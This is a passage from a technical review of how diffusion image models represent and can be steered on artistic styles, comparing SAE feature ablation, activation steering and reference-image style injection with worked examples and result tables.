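Here $\mu_{\text{style}}$ is the feature's average value in images of the target style, and $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is its average over the whole validation set. The multiplier $\gamma$ is −1 for all styles. The threshold excludes positions where the feature is barely active. After decoding, the method adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, so only the selected feature's contribution to the activation changes.

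This does more than switch the feature off. With $\gamma = -1$ and decoder direction $f$, the activation changes by

$$\Delta h = (s' - s)\,f = -(1 + \mu_{\text{style}})\,s\,f$$

Setting the feature to zero would subtract only its own contribution, $s f$. If $\mu_{\text{style}}$ is 2, the method subtracts three times that amount, which could also cancel some of the style that other components supply. To show that the model needs the feature itself, a researcher should also try setting it to zero.

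The table compares SAeUron with UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly, and with ESD and CA, which retrain the model. The figures for the other methods come from UnlearnCanvas.

| Method | Target style suppressed | Other styles retained | Objects retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.76% | 98.70% | 98.10% |
| ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% |
| UCE | 98.40% | 60.22% | 47.71% |
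| CA | 60.82% | 96.01% | 92.70% |

SAeUron ranks third on suppression alone, but it does far less damage than the two methods above it. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model relies on a few directions in `up.1.2` to draw these styles.

However, both the generator and the SAE had been trained on the styles in the test. When Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE on only 25 of the styles, it suppressed the style in 99.76% of images for those 25, but in 51.00% for the 25 it had not been trained on. Removing one of these untrained styles also did more damage to other styles, leaving only 67.38% of their images recognizable. The researchers included stained glass only as content, in a prompt for a Gothic cathedral with stained-glass windows, which they used with every style.

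In their activation maps, the style features were active on characteristic patterns in the background but not on the object. Cywiński and Deja take this as a sign of precision, but if a stained-glass feature behaved this way, disabling it might remove the panes around the cat and leave those on its body. A classifier applied to the whole image could still count this as a success, so the cat is worth scoring separately.

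### Trying to bring the style back

If rewording the prompt restores the style, the model has another way to produce it. To look for such a prompt, Cywiński and Deja optimized five extra tokens at the start of the prompt for 40 iterations. This attack only slightly reduced SAeUron's suppression of styles, whereas the same kind of attack had reduced suppression to below 60% for all nine methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. SAeUron's small drop strengthens the case that the fine-tuned model depends on the features that SAeUron changes to produce those styles, although a longer search might still find a prompt that restores them.

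The attack's much higher measured success on objects was misleading. In most cases the removed object was still missing and nothing had replaced it, but the classifier always outputs an object label, and sometimes that label was the removed object's. The average CLIP similarity between the image and the removed object's name rose only from 0.2329 to 0.2403.

Removing several styles in succession can also reveal hidden dependence. Cywiński and Deja removed six styles, including Byzantine, Ukiyoe and Van Gogh, and SAeUron retained other content much better than the competing methods. In Zhang and colleagues' test, UCE's average retention fell from 81.42% to 29.38% after the second removal. With several methods, removing a new style also brought back some of the earlier ones, so the earlier removals hadn't erased them from the model.

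### When several features carry one concept

SAeUron needed an average of 1.9 features to remove an object, and the researchers had to tune the multiplier for each object, using values from −1 to −30. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of difficulty to feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several features. If an SAE splits stained glass this way, disabling only one of the features would leave part of the style.

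To solve this, they continue training the SAE with labels taken from the prompts. They assign each concept the feature that already responds to it most selectively, then add a loss that encourages this feature to be active whenever the concept is present. Another loss discourages style features and object features from being active together. They can then remove a concept by changing only one feature.

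Cassano and colleagues focus on objects because they consider styles easier to remove. They report a 9.22% improvement over SAeUron on objects, and an average score of 94.85% across objects and styles. Labelled training can't show how many features an ordinary SAE would use for a style. But it leaves the generator unchanged, so cleanly removing a style would still be evidence that the generator uses the resulting direction.

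### Ten styles in two fast transformers

Xu and colleagues adapted SAeUron's rule to SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They didn't fine-tune either generator on the styles, and they used general-purpose SAEs. They tested 15 dictionaries for each generator, all at layer 14, on the ten styles that their retrained classifiers recognized reliably. The procedure for each dictionary was as follows:

1. Generate images of eight objects in each style, and average every feature's value over all image tokens in the first pass through the transformer.
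2. For each style, choose the feature whose share of the total activation is highest compared with the other nine styles.
3. Set the threshold $\kappa$ to this feature's average value over all ten styles, and the scale $\beta$ to minus its average value in the target style.
4. Generate the test images. Wherever the feature's value exceeds $\kappa$, multiply it by $\beta$.
5. Generate them again with the feature, threshold and scale of another style. This is the mismatched control.

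In an invented example, the watercolor feature averages 0.5 in watercolor images and 0.05 in each of the other nine styles. The threshold is then (0.5 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.095, and the scale is −0.5. If the feature's value at a position is 0.08, it is below the threshold and stays the same, while a value of 2.0 is multiplied by the scale and becomes −1.0.

The 40 test images for each style covered eight subjects, including cats, horses, trees and buildings. The researchers measured retention by applying the same intervention to 360 images in the other nine styles and 40 images with no style in the prompt. Prompts, starting noise and sampling settings were the same in every condition.

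For each generator, they then picked the dictionary with the highest suppression among those that kept both retention scores at 90% or more. On SANA-Sprint, disabling the target style's feature suppressed the style in 53.8% of images, compared with 3.5% for disabling the mismatched feature. On Nitro-1-PixArt, the figures were 44.0% and 1.2%. The classifiers mislabelled similar shares of the unmodified images, 3.5% for SANA-Sprint and about 1.2% for Nitro-1-PixArt, so disabling the mismatched feature had no measurable effect on average.

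The averages hide large differences between styles:

| Target style | Suppressed on SANA-Sprint | Suppressed on Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil Drawing | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Van Gogh | 100.0% | 52.5% |
| Mosaic | 100.0% | 32.5% |
| Ukiyoe | 75.0% | 2.5% |
| Blossom Season | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Watercolor | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Comic Etch | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Pop Art | 5.0% | 92.5% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5.0% | 0.0% |
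| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 90.0% |

On SANA-Sprint, the intervention suppressed six styles in at least two thirds of the images and had little or no effect on the other four, so no style was close to the average. On Nitro-1-PixArt, Blossom Season scored 10%, the same as the mismatched feature. Mosaic is the closest of the ten styles to stained glass, but its results differ so much between the generators that they give little idea of what to expect from that style.

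A model may have a compact representation of a style even if the score is low. The dictionary may lack a suitable feature, the style may depend on several features, or the model may add the style after layer 14. Suppression was much higher in SAeUron's main test, which used a block chosen for its effect on style and an SAE trained on the styles being tested. For styles missing from the SAE's training data, SAeUron suppressed the style in about half of the images, similar to the averages here. Training on the target styles may therefore explain much of the difference, although the two studies also used different generators and classifiers.

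### How the control exposes a false success

Some dictionaries suppressed the target styles much more often than the ones Xu and colleagues picked:

| Generator and dictionary | Target suppressed | Suppressed by mismatched feature | Other styles retained | Objects retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, TopK (picked) | 53.8% | 3.5% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| SANA-Sprint, L1 | 89.0% | 49.5% | 52.6% | 57.8% |
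| SANA-Sprint, JumpReLU with LayerNorm | 89.2% | 21.5% | 78.7% | 84.2% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, JumpReLU, centered (picked) | 44.0% | 1.2% | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, JumpReLU with LayerNorm | 86.0% | 50.7% | 50.8% | 73.5% |

Much of the L1 dictionary's apparent success on SANA-Sprint comes from general damage to the images. Disabling the feature chosen for the target style removed that style from 89.0% of images, but disabling a feature chosen for another style also removed it from 49.5%. Only 52.6% of images in other styles remained recognizable.

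The JumpReLU dictionary with LayerNorm, which normalizes each activation before encoding it, is harder to judge. Its features affect their own styles more than others, with a difference of 67.7 percentage points between target and mismatched features, compared with 50.3 points for the dictionary the researchers picked. But they also disrupt about a fifth of the images in other styles. The dictionary would be reasonable to use for finding style features, but poor for removing them without affecting other styles.

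The mismatched control is not independent of the score for retained styles. For example, disabling the Mosaic feature while drawing a watercolor can serve as the control for Watercolor, but it also tests whether the Mosaic intervention retains other styles. In every row of the table, the control's score is within four points of the share of other styles lost. The two scores should therefore count as one piece of evidence. The control is still useful because it measures damage on the same scale as suppression.

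A feature specific to Mosaic will rarely exceed its threshold in a watercolor image, so the mismatched intervention may change the activations very little. In that case, the control can't show whether any equally large change would have removed the watercolor style. Adding a random direction of the same length at the same positions would test this.

Some of the variation between dictionaries may come from the intervention rule. The scale $\beta$ is an average feature value, so it depends on the units the SAE works in. If an SAE divides its input by ten, its feature values and $\beta$ become about ten times smaller, and the intervention comes closer to setting the feature to zero. Dictionaries whose inputs were divided by a fixed scale had the lowest suppression in five of the six combinations of generator and SAE type. Their features might have looked better if the researchers had matched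 the size of the change across dictionaries.

### What the scores miss

Xu and colleagues picked the two dictionaries using the same images on which they report results, so 53.8% and 44.0% are probably somewhat too high. The bias may be small on SANA-Sprint, where the next-best dictionary that met the retention limits scored 38.0%. On Nitro-1-PixArt, the next-best one scored 41.5%, much closer to the chosen dictionary. Choosing the dictionary on four subjects and testing it on the other four would avoid this bias.

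The limits also apply only to averages over the ten styles. On Nitro-1-PixArt, disabling the Pencil Drawing feature left 77.8% of images in other styles recognizable, so the high suppression for Pencil Drawing came with more damage to other styles than average.

The classifier can also miss traces of the old style. In some of the researchers' images of cats, brushwork, mosaic structure, saturated color or an etched look remained visible even though the classifier no longer chose the target style. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. Using CSD to measure how much of the style remains would give partial credit for partial removal, whereas a classifier counts the style as either present or removed.

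The object score is also incomplete. It covers only images with no style in the prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the cat was still there in the images where the style disappeared. On SANA-Sprint the score was 92.5% for all ten target styles, possibly because style features are rarely active in images with no style in the prompt.

### Running the test on stained glass

For stained glass, a researcher could choose the feature using half of the subjects and run the following conditions on the other half, with the same seeds throughout:

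| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| "A cat, stained glass" and "a cat", both unmodified | The style scores with and without the style |
| Stained-glass cat, feature set to zero | Whether the panes disappear and the cat remains |
| Stained-glass cat, feature reversed | Whether a stronger push removes more of the style |
| Stained-glass cat, random change of the same size | Whether any large change removes the style |
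| Mosaic and watercolor cats, feature set to zero | Whether other styles survive |
| Photograph of a cat under a stained-glass window, feature set to zero | Whether the window survives |

If setting the feature to zero removes the panes and the random change doesn't, the model probably needs the feature to draw the style. If only reversing the feature removes them, the feature can push the image away from stained glass, but the model may not need it. If the window disappears from the photograph, the feature represents stained glass as a material or an object, and disabling it would also alter ordinary pictures of churches.

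## Adding a style direction during generation

Switching a feature off shows whether the model needs it for a style. To test whether a direction is sufficient, a researcher uses a prompt that doesn't mention the style, such as "a cat", and adds the direction to the activations while the model generates the image:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength. If panes and lead lines appear on the cat, adding the direction is sufficient to produce stained glass with that prompt, at that layer and strength. Using the same seed with $\alpha = 0$ shows what the model would have drawn without the added direction, and using a random direction of the same length shows how any change of that size affects the image.

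In an early example of this kind of steering in diffusion models, Kwon and colleagues (2023) worked on the bottleneck, or middle block, of the U-Net. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) describe the bottleneck as having a largely linear space in which scaling a single vector gradually changes an attribute of the image. Later methods add the direction at other layers, and many derive it from pairs of prompts.

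### Averaging the difference between paired prompts

The simplest way to get a direction is to run $n$ matched prompt pairs and average the differences in activation:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(h_k^{\text{glass}} - h_k^{\text{neutral}}\big), \qquad v = \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

In this invented example, each activation has only three numbers. The first two rise with lead lines and saturated color, and the third depends on the subject and its surroundings.

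| Subject | Neutral | Stained glass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 1, 2) | (6, 5, 3) | (2, 4, 1) |
| Teapot | (1, 2, 5) | (4, 7, 4) | (3, 5, −1) |
| Bicycle | (2, 0, 3) | (6, 3, 3) | (4, 3, 0) |

The average difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so $v$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number cancels because it rises for the cat and falls for the teapot. If every stained-glass picture contained a church, that difference would not cancel, and the direction would add churches along with the stained glass.

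Suppose the prompt "a dog" gives the activation (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Many methods rescale the activation to its original length after adding the direction, so that later layers receive values of a familiar size. The table shows the result at three strengths:

| Strength $\alpha$ | After adding $\alpha v$ | After rescaling to length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (2.9, 2.2, 2.0) | (2.1, 1.6, 1.4) |
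| 3 | (3.8, 3.4, 2.0) | (2.1, 1.9, 1.1) |
| 9 | (7.4, 8.2, 2.0) | (2.0, 2.2, 0.5) |

The style direction contains nothing about the dog, but at the highest strength only about a quarter of the third number, which represents the dog, is left. Adding the direction at that strength makes the activation almost four times its normal length, and rescaling it to normal length shrinks the third number. Even a style direction with no subject content can therefore erase the subject if it is added too strongly.

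### Cross-attention vectors in CASteer and EquiSteer

CASteer (2025) applies this idea to cross-attention. According to *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026), CASteer uses prompt pairs to compute a separate vector for each cross-attention layer at each denoising step. SDXL has 70 such layers, so 50 steps would require 3,500 vectors. During generation, the method adds the vector for the current layer and step to the layer's output at every image position. A positive strength amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

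EquiSteer is a closer precedent for forcing a style than CASteer, because it adds concepts, whereas CASteer is mainly used to suppress them. EquiSteer's concepts, however, are gender, race and age. When a prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" leaves gender open, it picks one at random and steers toward it by adding vectors to cross-attention. This reduced the average imbalance between groups by up to 87% across Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL and SANA.

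Plain addition was unreliable, however. A low strength sometimes failed to overcome the model's default, and a high one could override an attribute specified in the prompt. When the activations already contained signs of another attribute, adding a new one gave mixed images. Adding a stained glass direction while generating "a cat, watercolor" could produce a similar mixture.

EquiSteer's remedy is to remove the competing attributes before adding the new one. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions for all the attributes, the update is

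$$h' = (I - UU^\top)\,h + \alpha v$$

For style, $U$ could include directions for watercolor, oil painting and stained glass. The first term removes the activation's components along those directions, and the second adds the chosen amount of the stained glass direction. If a style direction partly overlaps with the direction for fur, the first term will also remove some of the information about the cat's fur.

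This method also calibrates $\alpha$ from examples. The researchers generate images from prompts that name the attribute and measure how far the activations at each position extend along its direction. They take the highest value in each image, average these values across images, and add the result at every position. For stained glass, this would add as much to plain background as to the densest part of the panes. An average over positions seems a better starting point for a style that covers the whole picture.

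Before steering, EquiSteer checks once, at the first denoising step, whether the prompt already specifies an attribute. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the intermediate cross-attention layers most clearly separated prompts that did from neutral ones. If a user wants stained glass only as a default style, a similar check could leave the prompt "a cat, watercolor" unsteered.

### Steering the text stream of FLUX.1

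FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers, so *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) instead steers the text stream after each of the 19 double-stream blocks and shifts the pooled CLIP embedding. It builds the directions from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", using the same seed for both. Each artist's style used 20 pairs, which took about 22 seconds to run on one A100 GPU because the method needs activations from only the first denoising step.

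They chose the output of a block instead of the update it computes, for a reason that follows from the residual stream. Let $X$ be the text state that enters a block and $R$ the update that the block adds, with a minus sign for the neutral prompt and a plus sign for the style prompt. Steering only the update, at full strength, gives

$$X^- + R^- + (R^+ - R^-) = X^- + R^+$$

but the style prompt would have given $X^+ + R^+$. The missing part, $X^+ - X^-$, is the style information that was in the text before this block. Adding the difference between the two outputs supplies it too.

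This argument covers only a single block. If a researcher steers all 19, each block after the first receives text that already contains the earlier additions, so adding the full output difference at every block counts the same style information repeatedly. This repetition matters less than it would with raw differences because the method sets the length of the addition separately, but it still makes the right strength hard to predict.

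Each token position also has its own direction. In another version of the method that steers the attention output, separate directions lowered the CLIP score for the cartoon dog Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9, while one direction averaged over all tokens lowered it only to 22.8. The separate directions also changed images of other characters more. They may depend on prompt length, because the style words come at a different position in a long prompt than in "an elephant in cyberpunk style".

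Konovalova and colleagues measured style only for removal, by subtracting the directions. They asked GPT-4o whether each image was in the artist's style, for Van Gogh and for Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist. They also checked four other styles in each case:

| Model and method | Van Gogh | Other older artists | McKernan | Other modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev, unmodified | 68.3% | 79.6% | 88.3% | 81.3% |
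| FLUX.1 dev, SHIFT | 10.0% | 76.3% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| FLUX.1 dev, ESD | 20.0% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 67.1% |
| FLUX.1 schnell, unmodified | 80.0% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 85.8% |
| FLUX.1 schnell, SHIFT | 20.0% | 81.3% | 30.0% | 75.3% |
| FLUX.1 schnell, UCE | 23.3% | 75.4% | 61.7% | 64.2% |

Steering removed most of Van Gogh's style and reduced the other older artists' styles by about 3 percentage points. It removed McKernan's style less completely and reduced the other modern styles by 10 to 14 points. The percentages for the two removed artists are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 images per condition, so the difference between 20.0% and 23.3% is too small to be meaningful. Steering's advantage over ESD and UCE for McKernan is much too large to be chance.

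Directions found in FLUX.1 schnell also worked in FLUX.1 dev, where they reduced recognition of Van Gogh's style to 20.0% and of McKernan's to 31.7%. A researcher can therefore look for a direction first in schnell, which is faster.

### Why a rule for removing a style may not add one

Konovalova and colleagues write that the same directions can also add styles, but their examples of adding and switching show smiles, ages and genders, and they don't score them. Their formula for the strength is also a poor fit for a neutral prompt:

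$$\alpha = \gamma\, c\, \eta, \qquad \eta \approx \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed base strength, $c$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the concept, limited to a set range, and $p$ is a classifier's confidence that the concept is present in the activations. The factor $\eta$ is at most 20.

These factors suit removal because they apply the push only where there is something to remove. For "a cat, stained glass", $p$ might be 0.95, which gives $\eta = 19$. For "a cat", $p$ might be 0.05, which gives $\eta \approx 0.05$. In the style experiments, the method also sets the strength to zero if the cosine similarity is below 0.2. With the same settings, trying to turn "a cat" into stained glass could easily add nothing.

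A fixed strength avoids this. In the study's tests, removing a single concept worked without the cosine factor, so the factor isn't essential to the method.

### Choosing blocks, denoising steps and tokens

The most detailed comparison of blocks and steps used Snoopy, who is content and not a style. Konovalova and colleagues subtracted his direction in different parts of FLUX.1 schnell, which generated each image in four steps:

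| Where the researchers steered | CLIP score for Snoopy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 28.0 |
| Pooled embedding only | 26.5 |
| Blocks 0 to 6, all steps | 21.7 |
| Blocks 6 to 12, all steps | 24.9 |
| Blocks 12 to 18, all steps | 26.2 |
| All 19 blocks, first two steps | 18.8 |
| All 19 blocks, last two steps | 26.5 |
| All 19 blocks, all steps | 18.7 |

The early blocks and early steps account for most of the effect. Steering the text in the last two steps gave the same score as using the pooled embedding alone. Directions computed separately for each step did no better than the direction from the first step. The importance of the early steps agrees with the earlier watercolor example, in which text features stopped having an effect halfway through generation. The middle of denoising is also worth testing when adding a direction to the image tokens, because a cartoon feature worked best then in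 Stable Diffusion 1.4.

A study of reinforcement learning helps with the choice between text and image tokens. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to raise a score, such as PickScore, which estimates how much people would like an image. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate models that others had tuned this way by adding constant vectors to the original model, using the same vectors for every prompt and token.

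On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors recovered 90.8% of the tuned model's gain in PickScore. They also reproduced a change in the overall look of the images, with color variation falling to 0.550 of its original level in the tuned model and 0.542 with the vectors. The researchers didn't test named styles, but this shows that adding constant vectors can change the color of many different pictures in a similar way.

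Vectors in the image stream alone recovered 84.9% of the PickScore gain, but most of the effect of the full set of vectors came through the text. When the image tokens attended to the original model's text keys and values, only 10.5% of the gain remained. This suggests trying the text stream first in a model with joint attention, then the image stream if the style should affect only one region, because image tokens correspond to places in the picture.

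The same constant vector can have a different effect on each prompt because attention combines it with the image's queries. In joint attention, adding the same vector to every text key changes how much attention each image position gives to the text as a whole. In a cross-attention layer, this would have no effect because it changes all of a position's scores by the same amount, which softmax ignores. Steering the values or the layer's output avoids this problem.

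### One guidance pass or both

With classifier-free guidance, the formula from the beginning can be rewritten as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)$$

Suppose steering changes each prediction by the same amount $\delta$. With $w = 4$, adding the direction only to the prompted pass changes the result by $5\delta$. Adding it to both passes gives $5\delta - 4\delta = \delta$, and adding it to the prompted pass while subtracting it from the unprompted pass gives $9\delta$. A direction that seems weak when added to both passes may therefore work well when added only to the prompted pass.

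Meral and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Vectors fitted only for the prompted pass recovered more of the gain than the full set, while vectors for the unprompted pass alone lowered the score. FLUX.1 dev normally runs a single pass, so there is no choice between passes.

### Finding a usable strength

The same value of $\alpha$ can be tiny relative to the activations in one layer and enormous in another, so it helps to express the strength as a fraction of the median activation length. The median is safer than the average because a few extreme positions can inflate the average. In the update that block 18 adds to the image stream of FLUX.1 schnell, Butt and colleagues found a few positions whose largest values were 120 to 160 times the median length. If 0.5% of positions were 140 times the median, as they assume in one estimate, the average would be about 1.7 times the median.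 Switching off the top 1% of positions left the images looking the same, so it is sensible to leave them out when averaging the differences between prompts.

A mean-difference vector can also be too short. For PickScore, adding the average activation change recovered 61.0% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Meral and colleagues raised this to about 79% by lengthening the vectors to match ones they had fitted directly. For rendering written words correctly, the average pointed largely in the wrong direction, since the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to it kept 96% of their gain. If a stained-glass direction does nothing, raising the strength is a reasonable first step, but it won't help if the direction misses the style.

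Higher strengths also change more of the image. Konovalova and colleagues measured this while removing glasses, hats and smiles from pictures of people. Without steering, these were present in about 85% of images. LPIPS, measured outside the place where the object had been, shows how much the rest of the picture changed:

| Base strength | Object still present | LPIPS outside the object |
|---|---|---|
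| 10 | 79.5% | 0.273 |
| 20 | 72.1% | 0.424 |
| 30 | 49.1% | 0.535 |

Even at the lowest strength, the surroundings changed noticeably, though most of the objects remained. Stained glass should change the whole picture, so a content score is more useful for it than LPIPS.

A researcher can try strengths such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 times the median length on a few subjects, then look more closely at the range where panes start to appear. The reported results should come from other subjects, all at the same strength.

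### Dense directions and single features

A mean-difference direction is dense, since it can use every number in the activation. The decoder direction of an SAE feature can too, but it represents only one entry in the dictionary. Xu and colleagues compared them in D-Scope's steering benchmark on SANA-Sprint, along with simply rewriting the prompt:

| Method | Gain in the target attribute (× 0.001) | Change outside the target region (× 0.001) |
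|---|---|---|
| Dense direction | 38.8 | 147.4 |
| Best single feature | 33.4 | 165.6 |
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 |

The dense direction was slightly better on both measures. The single feature achieved 86% of the dense direction's gain and changed the surroundings 12% more, which is a small loss for a direction that a researcher can inspect and name. Rewriting the prompt produced about the same gain as the dense direction but changed the surroundings 2.7 times as much.

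The benchmark tests local attributes, such as the color or material of one object, and not styles that cover a whole image. The main disadvantage of rewriting the prompt here is that it also changes the background. That would matter much less for a style, because changing "a cat" to "a cat, stained glass" should change the background too. The comparison also uses the best strength for each case, so someone who has to choose one strength in advance would probably get smaller gains from either direction.

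For a style, the dense direction is quicker to build and doesn't require the SAE to have learned stained glass, but it contains everything that differed between the prompt groups. Directions for related concepts can also be hard to tell apart. Konovalova and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.886 between their directions for six kinds of unsafe content. If the directions for stained glass and mosaic were that similar, adding either would mostly add what they share. Subtracting the mosaic direction from the stained-glass one, or using mosaic prompts as the neutral half of the pairs, would test whether anything specific to glass remains.

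### When a straight line skips the middle

Butt and colleagues found that halving the strength $\alpha$ often doesn't produce a partial style, such as a cat that looks only partly like stained glass. With a linear direction, the image tended to keep its old attribute over a range of strengths and then jump to the new one.

They tested ten attributes in FLUX.1, each with five ordered levels. For hair, these were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. They generated all five from the same starting noise and compared the activations at block 18. The three middle levels lay well off the line from straight to coily, where they would fall if hair curliness were linear. The same was true of the other attributes. The part of the change perpendicular to the line was typically more than 0.7 of the whole, which the researchers take to mean that at most 30% of the change lies along the line.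 If 0.7 is a ratio of lengths, though, the part along the line could be as much as $\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2} \approx 0.71$ of the whole, so a straight direction captures more of the change than the 30% figure suggests.

Their remedy, KANSteer, learns a curve $g(z)$ through the activations. A small network $e$ estimates where the current activation $h$ is on the curve, and steering moves it along by $\alpha$:

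$$h' = h + g\big(e(h) + \alpha\big) - g\big(e(h)\big)$$

The direction of the edit now depends on the starting point. For example, the edit that makes straight hair wavy can differ from the one that makes wavy hair curly. If the curve is a straight line, the formula reduces to adding $\alpha v$.

With FLUX.1 schnell at one step, the curve brought the images closer than the linear direction did to those the model produces from the corresponding prompts. FID, a distance between two collections of images, fell from 47.9 with the linear direction to 28.6 with the curve. Directional CLIP similarity, which measures whether the image changed in the intended way, rose from 0.108 to 0.170. The curve also worked better at four steps and in FLUX.1 dev. When both methods were fitted on only the first three levels, the curve was better at reaching the last two.

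On new images, the curve still left 46.7% of the variance in the activation changes unexplained, compared with 61.9% for the line. The improvement varied by attribute. Changes in age lay fairly close to a line, while changes in hair and facial expression curved more.

None of the ten attributes was a rendering style. Hair has obvious levels between straight and coily, but it's less clear what lies between a photograph and stained glass. A researcher could write a sequence such as "a photo", "a photo with dark outlines", "a drawing with flat colors and dark outlines" and "stained glass", but a different sequence might give a different curve. If the goal is only to produce the full style, a jump may be acceptable.

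Averaging style scores over many images can hide sudden changes in individual ones. If ten cats each turn into glass suddenly, but at different steering strengths, their average style score will rise gradually. It helps to also look at how each image changes as the strength increases.

### Directions from sentences in token-by-token models

Some models generate text and images one token at a time with the same weights, so a direction found in sentences can be used directly in image generation. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three such models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. For each concept, the researchers averaged the differences within 100 pairs of short sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". As the model generated each image token, they added the direction to it in a group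 of neighboring layers.

These models have no denoising steps to choose, but the choice of layer still matters, and the sentence directions steered images best in the middle layers of all three. In UniAR, they had on average 84% of the effect of directions from edited image pairs. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, they worked better than the image directions, mostly because the latter were weak. The eight concepts tested included emotion, size and color, but no rendering styles. The direction for left and right failed in most settings.

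Two further examples are closer to style. When the researchers added a direction taken from formal and colloquial sentences to UniAR's images, people wore more formal clothes and the designs became minimalist and luxurious. A direction from English to French sentences made pictures more historical and ornate, but it also added mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and a vintage car, even though there were no roofs or cars in the sentences.

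A style direction built from text can also leak content. Sentences about stained glass could bring in churches even if none of them mentions one. But text pairs are much easier to make than image pairs, so a researcher could build one direction from each and compare how many churches appear in the generated images.

Steering strength did not need to be set very precisely in these models. At 60% of the tested range, images had over 90% of the maximum effect and were still about 90% as coherent as unsteered ones. Each model's range extended just past the point where its images broke down, so these percentages depend on where that point was.

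### Diagnosing failures

If the picture remains an ordinary cat at every strength, the first causes to check are a late denoising step, a layer with little influence, and adding the direction to both guidance passes, which leaves only a small effect. The next step is to try a prompt closer to the style, such as "a painting of a cat", because the anime feature in FLUX.1 changed a cartoon but not a person. The model must also be able to draw the style. Meral and colleagues found that constant vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of what fine-tuning had taught a model about the faces of six fictional people. If the prompt "a cat, stained glass" never produces stained glass, a direction computed from those images probably won't either.

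A sudden jump in style requires smaller changes in strength around that point. If the image still jumps straight from photograph to finished glass, a curve through intermediate styles may help.

Adding a style direction can also change an image's content, for example by changing a pose, removing a cat or adding a church. If the church appears even at low strengths, the direction itself probably contains it, and the prompt pairs need changing. If the cat disappears only at high strengths, the added direction is probably overwhelming the rest of the activation, as it did in the three-number example.

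Broken images are the hardest to score automatically, because a classifier may label fragments of color and dark lines as stained glass. Konovalova and colleagues saw a related failure when they removed the upper limit on their cosine factor: while suppressing nudity, the model sometimes removed the whole person and left an incoherent image. A nudity detector would count that as a success. For stained glass, the equivalent check is to ask people first whether the picture still shows a cat, and then whether the cat is made of glass.

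## Injecting features from a reference image

A photograph of a stained-glass panel specifies a style in more detail than the words "stained glass", which don't indicate how thick the lead lines are or how large the panes are. Style injection copies features, or statistics of features, from such a reference image into the generation of another picture, instead of adding a direction computed from prompts. The hard part is copying the style without also copying the subject of the reference, such as a saint or a lily.

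Researchers use reference images for two tasks. In the first, the user has a photograph of a cat and wants the same cat in the same pose but made of glass, so the method must preserve the photograph's layout. In the second, the user has only the prompt "a cat", and the model can generate any pose.

### Gram matrices and AdaIN

Kulkarni (2026), in *Scheduled Style Injection*, traces neural style transfer to Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, who in 2016 took an image's style from statistics of its features in VGG, a network trained to classify photographs. At a layer with $C$ channels, the activations for an image form a matrix $F$ with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix is

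$$G = FF^\top, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}\,F_{jp}$$

Entry $G_{ij}$ is large if channels $i$ and $j$ tend to be active at the same positions. If one channel responds to dark lines and the other to saturated blue, for example, $G_{ij}$ is large when the two often occur together. Gatys and his coauthors took the Gram matrices from the style image and the activations themselves from the content image, then adjusted the pixels of a new image until it matched both. *Harnessing the Latent Diffusion Model for Training-Free Image Style Transfer* (Masui, Otani et al., 2024) reports that methods that optimize pixels like this take tens to hundreds of seconds per image.

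Huang and Belongie's adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN (2017), needs only one pass through a network, although someone first has to train a decoder that turns the altered features back into an image. It gives every channel of the content image the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the style image:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

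Here $x$ is a channel of the content image, $y$ is the same channel of the style image, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions. Suppose the content channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the style channel has mean 5 and standard deviation 3. A position with value 3 is one standard deviation above the content mean, so it becomes 3 × 1 + 5 = 8, which is one standard deviation above the style mean.

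### Whether matching statistics can draw lead lines

Both methods add up or average over positions, so they discard where things are. If a channel has the value 10 on dark lines, which cover a tenth of the picture, and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3. Both numbers are the same whether the dark tenth is a network of lead around the panes or a single black stripe along the bottom. A Gram matrix also discards position, but each activation covers a small neighborhood of the image, so the statistics do reflect short stretches of line.

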